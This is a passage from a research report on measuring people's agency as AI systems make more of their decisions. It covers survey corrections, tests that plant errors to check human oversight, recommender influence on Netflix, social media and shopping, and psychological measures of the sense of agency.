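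If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the total. Let T be the true share, p the share that the survey shows, s the share of AI-made decisions that people notice, and f the share of other decisions that they wrongly attribute to AI. Then

p = sT + f(1 − T)

and solving for T gives

T = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the first survey this gives (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.40, and for the second (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.60, as it should. The formula fails if s equals f, because people would then report AI equally often whether or not it was involved.

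Finding s and f is difficult. Researchers need a subsample of people whose logs show which decisions an AI system actually made, and they need a new subsample for each survey. If they applied the first survey's noticing rate to the second, they would get 0.15 / 0.45, or 33%, and would still report a fall. They also need separate rates for groups that differ in how often they notice AI-made decisions, such as older and younger people, and a fixed rule for what counts as an AI-made decision.

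The subsample has to be large. Suppose the logs in the second survey contain 120 AI-made decisions, of which people noticed 36. The noticing rate is 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily lie between 22% and 38%. The formula then gives a true share of AI-made decisions between 45% and 88%. With 1,200 such decisions, the range for the true share narrows to roughly 55% to 67%, before allowing for error in the survey itself.

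The formula also corrects only the total, so it cannot show which of the people who answered "no" were wrong. For some decisions, respondents and researchers may have no log to consult. Hospitals, for example, may use AI without patients seeing it. Gleeson's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 53% of adults felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare. Few of them are likely to know who listed the options for their last treatment.

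### Planted errors

Neither the module nor the logs can show whether Ben used his judgement. The time he spends on each message is a clue, but he could be looking at the screen while thinking about something else. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests planting errors, which is a more direct test.

In one possible test, Ben agrees in advance that some of his assistant's requests will be false, at unannounced times over six months. The researchers alter ten of 200 requests so that each breaks a rule Ben has set, for example by exceeding his price limit or leaving out cover he asked for. The altered requests never take effect, even if he approves them. Ana receives no requests and checks monthly reports instead, so the researchers put ten errors among 200 entries in those reports.

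The score is the share of planted errors a person catches, minus the share of correct entries they wrongly reject. Suppose Ana catches eight of ten planted errors and wrongly rejects four of the 190 correct entries. She scores 80% − 2% = 78%. Ben catches no errors and rejects nothing, so he scores zero. Someone who rejected every entry would also score zero, because they would catch all the errors but reject all the correct entries too. Ten errors are enough to separate Ana from Ben but not to measure either precisely. Someone who catches none of the ten might still catch up to about a quarter of errors in the long run.

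A low score need not be the person's fault. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how well people check the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. If Ana's monthly report were as badly designed as that list, she might do no better than Ben. She would still have lost control of her contracts, but the remedy would be a better report. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is also a reason not to replace the test with a question about how carefully people check.

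People who know that the test includes planted errors will read more closely, at least at first, so results from the early weeks probably overstate how carefully they usually read. Planting errors often would teach Ben to look for them, which might be good for him but would spoil the measurement. The researchers also need the provider's help to alter the messages, and a provider has little reason to want a low score published.

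Some misses are deliberate. Ana might see that a renewal is two euros over her limit and decide it is not worth an email. After the six months, the researchers can go through the missed errors with her and ask which ones she saw and let pass. If she can explain why, those count as her decisions, whereas Ben will be seeing most of his missed errors for the first time.

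## The share of choices that begin with a recommendation

Planted errors test how well people review a system's work at the end of a decision. Companies hold far more data about how decisions start. When someone plays a film or opens a product page, the service usually records whether they came from a recommended row, a search or an outside link. Its analysts can then calculate, without surveying users, what share of choices began with a recommendation. Researchers still quote the best-known figure of this kind, Netflix's 80%, which dates from 2015.

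### Origin share and causal share

Suppose a person makes N choices in a month, R of them begin with a recommendation, and the person would have made A of those R choices anyway. Then

origin share = R / N

causal share = (R − A) / N

If someone watches 100 hours of films and series, and 80 of those hours begin with a recommendation, the origin share is 80%. If they would have watched 60 of those 80 hours anyway, the causal share is 20%.

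A company can read N and R from its logs. Nobody can observe A, because it depends on what the person would have done without the recommendation, so researchers have to estimate it by comparison. Logs miss some influence. If a subscriber notices a film on the home page on Monday and searches for it by name on Friday, the logs record the choice as starting with a search. So in principle, a causal share could be larger than the origin share.

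"Anyway" can also mean two things. Suppose a service removes its recommendations and a subscriber still watches 100 hours a month, but spends 20 of those hours on different films. Researchers would attribute 20% of the viewing to the recommendations if they compared titles, but none of it if they compared total hours. A streaming company cares mostly about the total, whereas a measure of individual agency has to reflect which films the person watched.

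A recommendation can enter a choice at different stages. A feed that starts playing a video both prompts the choice of what to watch and makes it. A chatbot that suggests three kettles to someone who asked for a kettle only lists options. An origin share counts both as choices that began with a recommendation unless researchers separate the two cases.

### Netflix's 80%

The 80% figure comes from two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the system "influences choice" for about 80% of hours streamed and that the other 20% came from search. Members found about two of every three hours they streamed on the home page. Netflix then had more than 65 million members. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 80% to the 97 billion hours that members watched in the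 first half of 2026. It cites the 2015 article, so the percentage may be more than a decade old.

The figure covers nearly everything on the screen except the search box. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's description of the recommender includes personalised rows, a row of popular titles and the "Continue Watching" row of titles a member has already started. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), a later Netflix study, does not count "Continue Watching" as a recommendation. The difference could be large. If 50 of a viewer's 100 hours are later episodes of series she already follows, 35 are new titles from the home page and 15 come from search, the share that begins with a recommendation is 85% on the broad definition and 35% on the narrow one.

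### Social media feeds

For social media, the best published figures come from a lawsuit, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). In November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not hold a monopoly. The court found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Both figures come from Meta's internal data from January 2025. They supported Meta's defence that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube, but the court accepted them after a long trial.

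Not all of the other 83% of Facebook time begins with a recommendation, because part of it goes to pages and public figures that users have chosen to follow. The court's distinction between "connected" content, from accounts a user has friended or followed, and "unconnected" content is more useful here. Reels, the short videos on both apps, are entirely unconnected, and an algorithm picks them. Americans spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, so more than half of their time there begins with a recommendation. On TikTok, people spend more than 70% of their time on the For You feed, where the algorithm chooses every video and the viewer decides only whether to keep watching.

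The share also depends on what counts as a friend's recommendation. Original posts from friends make up fewer than 15% of the posts that users see in Facebook's News Feed, but another Meta document puts the share at 25%, possibly because it includes posts that friends reshare. Usually both the friend and the algorithm put a reshared video in front of the user, so it is hard to count as the recommendation of only one. The court found that people now mostly share things in private messages, so some of the influence that friends lost in the feed may have moved to group chats, which a feed's figures leave out.

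### Purchases that begin with an AI assistant

Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, has published the most direct figures on AI assistants. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, a Salesforce manager said in November 2026 that 20% of shoppers start looking for products by asking a chatbot, while about 8% had let an agent buy something for them. *Salesforce* (2026), from the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, describes a Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 people in four English-speaking countries with similar results. In that survey, 31% had tried a personal AI agent, and 19% of those users had used it at the payment stage, which is about 6% of everyone asked.

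Salesforce also forecast that AI would influence 21% of online sales, worth $75.8 billion, during Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday. This figure is harder to interpret because "influence" could cover anything from an agent that picked the product to one that answered a question about delivery. Salesforce made a similar claim about 20% of orders a year earlier, and TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little data from outside the company to confirm it.

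Adobe, whose software measures traffic on shopping sites, counts only visits that start when someone clicks a link in an AI service. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026), these visits to US shops rose by 91% in a year, but Adobe did not publish their share of all visits or revenue. That share can't be calculated from growth alone. If total visits stayed level and AI links brought 1% of them in 2025, they would bring about 2% now; if they brought 10%, they would now bring about 19%. Adobe did give shares of Cyber Monday revenue for other channels, including 31.5% for paid search and 25.1% for affiliates and partners, a group that includes influencers. A large part of online shopping therefore already began with someone else's paid suggestion before AI assistants became common.

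Adobe also reports that AI visitors were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) contrasts this with figures from Quantum Metric, another analytics firm, which found that over the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01% of AI-referred visits led to a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all visits. The days and the comparison groups differ, so both may be right. Neither finding shows whether using AI affected the decision to buy, since a person who has already chosen a kettle in a chat will click through when they are ready to pay.

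Two answers in the Salesforce survey come closer to the causal share. Among people who use AI for shopping, 30% said the tools often suggest brands they did not know, which they could not have searched for by name. Among all respondents, 11% said they would avoid a purchase if an assistant advised against it. An origin share cannot include this influence, because no purchase takes place.

### Amazon: clicks that would have happened anyway

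Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations took shoppers to products they would not otherwise have looked at. In their example, a shopper comes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a hat recommended beside them and clicks on it. Many such shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway, so the recommendation saved them some typing but did not change what they looked at. Sharma, Hofman and Watts call these "convenience clicks".

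The data came from 2.1 million people who had installed a browser toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. Over nine months from September 2013, they made 23 million visits to Amazon product pages. Amazon's web addresses at the time contained a code showing how each visitor had arrived, so the share of visits that began with a recommendation was easy to count. It was about 30% overall, a little lower for books, and more than half for shoes and clothing. It fell to about 25% over the winter holidays, perhaps because people buying gifts already knew what they wanted.

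To estimate how many clicks the recommendations caused, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly rose to at least five times its usual level, for example after an author appeared on television. They kept only cases where direct visits to the recommended products stayed steady, which suggests that interest in those products had not changed. If so, any extra clicks on the recommendations came from people who would not otherwise have looked at them.

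In an invented example, a book normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of the visitors click on a recommended book. After a television interview, it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks, while direct visits to the recommended book stay the same. The 500 extra visits produced 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the usual 100 visits would account for at most three caused clicks a day, so at least nine of the usual 12 were convenience clicks.

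Across more than 4,000 such surges, the rate was close to 3%, and recommendations caused at most about a quarter of the clicks on them. If the same fraction held for every kind of recommendation on the site, an origin share of 30% would correspond to a causal share of at most 7.5%. That extrapolation is uncertain because the estimate covers only one list, "Customers who bought this also bought", and only people who arrived in a surge. If they came out of curiosity and were less inclined to browse than ordinary shoppers, the true fraction is higher. The study also counts page views because it could not reliably identify purchases.

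An experiment that did switch recommendations off produced a similar estimate. According to Sharma, Hofman and Watts, Belluf and colleagues randomly assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site in 2012 to browse with or without recommendations for a month. Those who saw recommendations viewed 5–9% more pages, so recommendations accounted for about 5–8% of the pages this group viewed. This counts only additional pages, so it misses cases where recommendations led shoppers to view different products but not more of them.

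### Netflix: replacing the recommender

Netflix's published studies change the recommender without turning it off. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million US members, then simulated the home page with other recommendation methods. Random recommendations cut the probability that a member watches anything on a given day by 16%. A list of the most popular titles, the same for everyone, cut it by 12%, and a standard method from about 2015 cut it by 4%. They think these estimates are probably too low, because members would come to trust a worse system less. To check the model, they ran a five-week experiment on groups of about a million members each, showing some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

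Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why members who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average member who is not. They attributed 51.3% of the gap to selection, meaning that the chosen members would have been more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% came from exposure, the effect of showing the title to anyone. The remaining 41.9% came from targeting, the extra response of the members the algorithm picked.

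These figures give a rough estimate of how much viewing of a recommended title depends on the recommendation:

1. Set the average member's chance of watching the title without a recommendation at 1 unit.
2. Exposure triples that chance, so it adds 2 units.
3. Those 2 units are 6.8% of the gap, so the whole gap is about 29 units.
4. Selection is 51.3% of the gap, or about 15 units, so the chosen members would have been at about 16 units without the recommendation.
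5. With the recommendation they are at about 30.

So roughly half of their viewing of that title on that day depends on the recommendation. This estimate averages over titles of very different popularity and is only approximate, but it is far above the 16% loss from random recommendations. Both results can be true because a member who does not see one title recommended will often watch another.

Neither result shows whether reliance on recommendations is growing. Aridor and colleagues have evidence for a short period, from an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix members. From February to April 2025, Netflix kept one group on a frozen version of its algorithms while the rest received each improvement as engineers released it. After 60 days, the group with the improved system had a 0.5% higher share of sessions that began with a recommended title. The change is relative, so a share of 60% would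 have become 60.3%. That group also watched 0.37% more hours and 1.2% more different titles, and their viewing was spread more evenly across the catalogue, with less going to the biggest hits.

The share of choices that begin with a recommendation can rise because recommendations have improved and people find more that they like, or because people have stopped looking elsewhere. The share alone does not show which. The experiment's sixty days were too short for anyone to forget how to find films without help. All of its researchers worked for Netflix, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

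### YouTube: bots that follow the recommendations

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes another approach, in which outside researchers compare automated accounts. Four bots first watch the same sequence of videos as a real user, so that YouTube has the same information about each. One bot then continues along the real user's path. The others follow simple rules, such as always playing the top "up next" video or choosing a random video from the sidebar or the home page. If the real user's path contains more of some kind of video than the rule-following bots' paths, the recommender alone does not explain the difference, and the user's own choices probably do.

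This design isolates the algorithm's effect more cleanly than any log does, and researchers can use it without the company's help. But the real user had the same recommendations on screen while choosing, so their path does not show what they would have watched without them. The bots behave more like Ben, since they accept whatever comes next without judging it.

The same study measures a recommender's "forgetting time", or how long it takes to stop reacting to an old viewing history. If Carla watched documentaries to move her recommendations away from crime dramas, her control would depend partly on whether her lists changed after ten films or 200.

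### A baseline for comparison

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt contrast Netflix with broadcast television, where a viewer could watch whatever was on perhaps 10 to 20 favourite channels. Measured by origin share, the schedulers' share of that viewer's choices was 100%, so Netflix's 80% would be a decrease. A high share shows a change only when compared with how the same choices began when editors, shops and friends did most of the filtering, and hardly anyone recorded that. Researchers starting now could at least count every outside source the same way, treating both a critic's article and a row on a home page as recommendations.

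They could also record how many separate sources a person draws on. Zielnicki and colleagues measure how concentrated viewing is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index can be calculated for titles across all members or for the sources of one person's choices. In both cases, it is the sum of the squared shares. If 40% of someone's films come from an app, 30% from friends and 30% from newspapers, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally used sources that would produce the same index, here about three. If everything comes from one app, the index is 1. People with three sources can more easily notice when one begins to serve them badly than people with only one.

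### Diversity, searching and other feeds

The variety of what people watch is often used to judge whether recommendations narrow their choices. In Netflix's studies, personalisation spread viewing across more titles, and in the simulation, a single list of popular titles would have raised the concentration index by 42.5%. These results describe the audience as a whole. If a million people each watched only their own favourite genre, total viewing would look very varied even though each person saw little variety. The number of different titles per member in the Aridor experiment is a better indicator for individuals, though it counts ten similar thrillers as ten titles.

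How easily people can find something for themselves is more informative than the share of choices that begin with a recommendation. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, a typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, which is less than 0.3% of the about 7,000 now in the US catalogue. Typing a search on a television is slow. Netflix also answers a search for a film it does not have with recommendations, so some of the 20% that "comes from search" may end in a recommendation too. A simple test is to ask people to name something they want to watch, hide the home page, and record whether they find it and how long it takes.

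The EU's Digital Services Act provides another possible indicator by requiring very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes. A person who has tried this version and gone back to the personalised one has made a choice between them, much as Ana did with her insurance. Someone who has never opened it may be satisfied, may not know that it exists, or may have given up looking for the setting, so researchers can conclude little from a low rate of use. They can use surveys to ask whether people know about the option, and logs to count how many who try it return to the personalised version. They should not treat the version without profiling as neutral, because it still needs some rule for what goes first. If that rule is popularity, the Netflix simulation suggests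 that everyone will watch much the same things.

Researchers could estimate the causal share for one person by replacing a volunteer's home page with a plain search box on randomly chosen evenings. After a few months, they could compare what the volunteer watched on those evenings with what they watched on the others. The volunteer would sometimes search for titles they had noticed on the home page the night before, so the test would understate the effect of recommendations, and one person's evenings would give only a rough figure.

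### Carla and Elif

Suppose that researchers could run such tests on Carla's films and on Elif's decisions about clinics, courses and bills. The numbers here are invented.

| | Own choices | Began with the system's suggestion | Of these, would have made anyway | Origin share | Causal share | Choices that do not depend on a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, five years ago | 100 | 80 | 60 | 80% | 20% | 80 |
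| Carla, now | 100 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 70% | 30 |
| Elif, before the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Elif, now | 10 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 50% | 5 |

Carla's origin share has stayed the same for five years because she still picks films from the lists, so a company's dashboard would show no change. Her causal share has risen from 20% to 70% because she no longer knows other ways to reach most of those films. An advantage of the causal share is that it rises as a person loses alternatives, even when the lists stay the same.

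Elif's shares, 60% and 50%, also look bad, and they would look like a sharp deterioration to anyone who entered zero for the years before. Her relatives made all of these choices then, so her shares for those years are undefined. The last column, which is the number of choices minus those that the system's suggestions caused, puts the two women in the right order. Carla's count falls from 80 to 30 and Elif's rises from zero to five. The count needs reading alongside the share, because Carla's count would also fall if she had a baby and watched fewer films. Elif also still needs the translation system to read her letters, which these measures leave out because a translation is not a recommendation.

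The causal share could also miss Carla's loss altogether. If five years of lists have taught her to like crime dramas, she will search for them on the evenings without recommendations, and the researchers will record that she would have watched them anyway. Netflix's decomposition has the same limit. It credits 51.3% of the gap to members' own inclinations, but the model infers those inclinations from viewing histories that earlier recommendations helped to produce. To detect this influence, researchers would need to vary people's lists at random for years, and Netflix's published experiments lasted weeks.

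## The sense of agency and how it is measured

When Carla presses play, she feels that she started the film, whatever formed her taste for crime dramas. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. People are usually barely aware of it. Someone who flips a switch and sees the lamp come on does not wonder who did it, but would notice at once if the lamp came on before they touched the switch.

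Individual agency is an ability and the sense of agency is an experience, so a person can have either without the other. Someone who presses a button that does not work at a pedestrian crossing may feel that they changed the lights. A measure of the experience is useful here only if the experience weakens when the ability does.

### A feeling and a judgement

Most researchers now distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, as Synofzik and co-authors did in 2008. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) describes the feeling as a low-level sense of having caused something, which needs no reflection, and the judgement as a considered verdict on whether one was in control. A driver using lane-keeping assistance may feel that she is steering because the car goes where her hands turn the wheel. If asked afterwards how far she was in control,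 she may remember that the assistance was on and report less control than she felt.

The feeling and the judgement draw on different information. According to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, the feeling depends on how well the brain's predictions match what the person then sees, hears and feels, how smoothly they selected the action, and how quickly the effect followed. The judgement also draws on beliefs, context and general knowledge. *The experience of agency* describes how the brain may weight each cue by its reliability in the situation, and notes that people also perceive their own actions differently depending on how pleasant or unpleasant the result is. A system that produces good results could therefore strengthen its user's sense of agency without giving them more control.

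### Ratings of control

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it right after an event. Le and colleagues had people rate their control on a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control"). Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used four statements about a robot arm, including "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". These ratings apply to one event and provide little information about the rest of a person's day.

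Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, wanted a measure of people's general beliefs about their own agency. They wrote 36 statements, asked 236 students in Israel how far they agreed with each, from 1 to 7, and then kept 13, partly on the basis of the answers. They expected a single dimension but found two, which they called positive and negative agency. Some of the statements are:

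| Positive agency | Negative agency |
|---|---|
| I am in full control of what I do | My actions just happen without my intention |
| The decision whether and when to act is within my hands | The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me |
| Things I do are subject only to my free will | I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else |

The two scores had a correlation of −0.39, so people who scored high on one had only a weak tendency to score low on the other. Negative agency still correlated with obsessive-compulsive symptoms after Tapal and colleagues controlled for depression and related beliefs, but positive agency did not. The scores were fairly stable over time. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, the correlations with their first answers were 0.78 and 0.74. Tapal and colleagues tested the scale only in Hebrew, but *Measuring the Sense of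 Agency*, *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* and *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* have since adapted it for French, German and Turkish speakers.

Tapal and colleagues deliberately kept success out of the scale, which measures whether people feel they control their body, thoughts and immediate surroundings, whether or not they get what they want. That makes it a cleaner measure of the sense of agency but a poorer one of individual agency, which includes bringing about the results one values. Dev could agree that he is in full control of what he does, because his assistant's handling of the bills doesn't affect his movements or his plans for the afternoon. The scale might work better for Elif. The outcomes must often have surprised her when she signed papers she couldn't read, and they should surprise her less now.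 Ben's approvals come close to actions that "just happen", but they take a few seconds of his day and he would hardly think of them when answering about his actions in general.

### Timing an action and its effect

Intentional binding is an indirect measure, which avoids asking about control at all. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, found that people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Their procedure works as follows:

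1. The participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms).
2. They press a key whenever they like, then report where the hand was when they pressed it.
3. In a separate block of trials, they hear a tone at an unpredictable moment and report where the hand was.
4. In further blocks, the key press produces the tone 250 ms later. The participant reports the time of the press in one block and of the tone in another.
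5. The researchers subtract the errors people made when each event occurred alone from the errors they made when the two occurred together.

Haggard and colleagues also used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make the participant's hand twitch, and played the same tone 250 ms after the twitch. The averages for their nine participants were:

| Event judged | Error when it occurred alone | Error when the tone followed the movement | Shift |
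|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 6 ms late | 21 ms late | 15 ms later |
| Tone after key press | 15 ms late | 31 ms early | 46 ms earlier |
| Twitch | 83 ms late | 56 ms late | 27 ms earlier |
| Tone after twitch | 15 ms late | 46 ms late | 31 ms later |

After a voluntary press, the two shifts make the press and the tone seem 61 ms closer together (15 + 46), about a quarter of the real gap. After a twitch, they make the twitch and the tone seem 58 ms further apart (27 + 31). Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain binds intentional actions to their effects, and other researchers began using the size of the shift to measure the feeling of agency.

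In a second experiment, with 12 new participants, the effect shrank quickly as the delay between the key press and the tone grew. When the delay was constant within a block, the tone seemed 97 ms early after a delay of 250 ms, 35 ms early after 450 ms and 11 ms early after 650 ms. When the delays varied unpredictably, the shift was 32 ms at 250 ms and disappeared at the longer delays. Binding suits actions with almost immediate effects, such as pressing a key to sound a tone or tapping a screen to change it. It is poorly suited to decisions like Ben's insurance renewal, which takes effect weeks after he approves it, and he may learn what it covers only when he makes a claim.

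Researchers can also measure binding without a clock, by asking people to hold down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last. They divide the length of the key press by the length of the real gap, so a ratio below 1 means the gap felt shorter than it was.

### Whether binding needs an intention

Besides not intending the twitch, the participant has no reason to think that a twitch they did not make caused the tone. According to *To Bind or Not to Bind*, the psychologist Marc Buehner found that people perceive an event as earlier whenever they understand what causes it, even if the cause is a machine. Intentional actions would then be one kind of cause that produces binding. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* cites a related result, in which binding disappeared when experimenters led people to believe that the two events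 were not causally connected.

*On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points to methodological flaws in the older comparisons and to newer studies in which unintended actions produced about as much binding as intended ones. It argues that causal inference explains the results with the magnetic pulse better than intention does. However, Le and colleagues cite a 2024 study that contradicts one of the newer findings. They defend binding as a marker of agency in voluntary action, provided that researchers compare it with a condition in which people only watch the same events. Others avoid the question by calling the effect "temporal binding".

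Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, tested intentional binding in joint actions. Participants pressed a button alone, with another person or with a computer, using devices that let them feel their partner's movements. The type of partner made no overall difference to binding. In pairs of people, those who reported a stronger sense of agency also showed stronger binding, and this matched a pattern in which one person led and the other followed. The link did not appear with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the movements and sensations are. This is a serious problem for using binding to measure agency with AI systems, because a very predictable system can still leave its user with nothing to decide.

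### Partners that can act on their own

Le and colleagues measured both ratings and binding in a task that people shared with an artificial partner. A circle grew on the screen. The later participants stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red first. Sometimes they worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling face that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that stopped the circle on 30% of trials, and only once it was large. After each trial, participants reproduced the length of the gap between a tone and the circle's change of colour, then rated their control. The comparison includes only trials in which the participant stopped the circle, so their action was the same with and without Bobby.

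The first experiment recruited 142 people online and analysed data from 123. The second recruited 110, analysed data from 102, and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| | Control rating, alone | Control rating, with Bobby | Gap ratio, alone | Gap ratio, with Bobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 68.7 | 63.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Second experiment | 71.6 | 62.0 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

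With Bobby, people felt less in control, but the gap seemed shorter, which is usually interpreted as a stronger sense of agency. When Bobby only watched, neither measure differed clearly from working alone. The fall in control ratings is well supported, but the evidence for the shorter gap is much weaker. By the statistical convention Le and colleagues use, it was inconclusive in the first experiment and only just reached the threshold when they combined the two experiments.

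They suggest that acting with Bobby present was more of a choice. A participant alone had to press or lose the most points, but with Bobby there they could have left it to him. If that is right, having a delegate available strengthens the low-level feeling of agency when people do act for themselves. Binding has also weakened with automation. Tapal and colleagues describe an aircraft navigation task, varied from full human control to full automation, in which binding depended on how much manual control people thought they had.

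The falling ratings are not a clear success for the measure either. Participants could stop the circle at any moment in both conditions, so they kept the same ability to act and lost only the certainty that the result would depend on them alone. By this report's standard, the drop in ratings is a false alarm of the kind that would count against Ana.

Collier and colleagues varied the amount of real control. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm towards a can with a joystick while software mixed their command with its own:

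movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

When the person pushes left and the software's path runs straight ahead, an α of 0.5 moves the arm diagonally, 45° away from the direction of the push. The difference is about 18° at α = 0.25 and about 72° at α = 0.75. At α = 1 the direction of the push has no effect, though the arm still moves only if the person pushes the joystick.

Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose, even though the arm took shorter paths, so the ratings did not just reflect good results. But Collier and colleagues cite other studies in which more automation improved the sense of agency. In one, people credited themselves with improvements that came from the assistance, even when they knew they were being assisted.

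The participants were also poor at noticing small changes. When α differed by 0.2 or more between two attempts, most could tell which had more assistance, but at 0.1 most thought the two were equal. The test was small, with five comparisons per person. If the same holds elsewhere, a system could take over a little more each year and its users might never notice any single increase.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, come closest to separating delegation from loss of control. They described four household robots to 21 people, who rated each on six statements based on the Tapal scale. Compared with a robot the user steered by remote control, one that acted by itself on what the user had taught it scored 0.87 points lower on a five-point scale, and one steered by an outside professional scored 2.00 lower. For a robot that acted by itself on the manufacturer's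 program, their statistical model adds both reductions and a correction of 0.98 for their overlap, giving −0.87 − 2.00 + 0.98 = −1.89. Who set the rules mattered about twice as much as whether the robot acted alone. By these ratings, Ana would lose some sense of agency by delegating, but much less than Dev. The participants were all under 35 and were only imagining the robots. They were also told who was in charge of each one, which real users of an app may never think about.

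### How the decision came about

Every experiment described so far gives people a goal, such as stopping a circle or picking up a can, and only the execution varies. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that the field has concentrated on control over outcomes and, to a lesser extent, over bodily movements. It has rarely measured what Kong calls decision-level agency, the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, even before any action. Kong regards deciding as an action in its own right, since a person selects, revises and withholds intentions, and thinks that generative AI mostly influences people while they are deciding.

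The argument is conceptual, without new data, but a review supports part of it. *Whose mind is it anyway* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025) screened 434 papers on human–computer interaction and found 27 that examined agency in technologies that extend human abilities. It concluded that there are no objective measures of agency for aids to thinking and deciding. It proposes recording electrical activity in the brain, which changed in 27 people who played a risky card game believing that an AI was helping them. The change could also come from closer attention or higher expectations, so it is not yet evidence of a change in agency.

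The usual measures miss the loss of agency in Ben's and Carla's cases. Suppose Ben's phone makes a sound a quarter of a second after he presses "approve". He intends to press, and the press causes the sound, so he should show normal binding whether binding depends on intention or causation. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggests a third account, in which controlling when something happens may be enough. Ben should show binding on this account too, even though the timing of the renewal is almost the only thing he controls. Carla presses play and the film starts at once, so binding would show no loss for her either. Ana and Dev press nothing, so there is no action to time.

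Ben is in nearly the same position as someone steering the robot arm at α = 1, who supplies only the go-ahead. Those participants felt the loss of agency because they could see the arm going somewhere they had not pushed it, but Ben never forms a wish that the result could contradict. Collier and colleagues propose using the angle between the person's command and the executed movement as a running measure of lost agency. This angle would stay at zero for both Ben, who gives no direction, and Carla, who gets exactly the film she picked.

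A measure of decision-level agency would at least address the decision itself. Researchers could ask Carla how far watching this film was her own idea, or whether she would have thought of it without the list. They could also vary what came before the choice, for example by letting her name a film before she sees any suggestions. But Kong defines decision-level agency as an experience too, so Carla may sincerely feel that the idea was hers even if her lists have shaped what occurs to her.

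### Use in a population survey

It's technically possible to measure binding in a survey. Le and colleagues ran their experiments over the internet, and *A HTML5 open source tool to conduct studies* (Garaizar, Cubillas and Matute, 2016) tested a free web version of the clock task in a laboratory and online. But each of Le and colleagues' participants worked through at least 72 trials, which took about 20 minutes, judging by the payment. The researchers excluded 13 of the first 142 participants because their screens refreshed at the wrong rate.

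The result would also reveal little about any one person. In the first experiment, Bobby lowered the average gap ratio by 0.07, but the standard deviation between people was almost 0.4. Age complicates comparisons between groups. *Age-related differences in temporal binding and the influence of action body parts* found that involuntary movements strongly shortened the perceived gap in older but not younger people, so a national average might shift just because the population had aged.

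Ratings are practical to collect in a survey, and researchers could ask for them after an item about one recent event, as in the draft module on who decides. The wording needs care. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, people who only watched the circle stop by itself still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average, so a survey answer of 32 can't be taken to mean that someone controls a third of the matter.

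Laboratories could help most by testing survey questions before anyone uses them. Researchers can set how much of an experiment's result depends on the participant, so they could try 20 wordings while varying that amount and keep those whose ratings fall with it. In a second set of trials, participants would write the rules, hand over the work and remain free to take it back, and a good question should then show little or no fall. This would select questions that Ana and Ben would score differently on. The broader autonomy scales that psychologists use in surveys could go through the same test.

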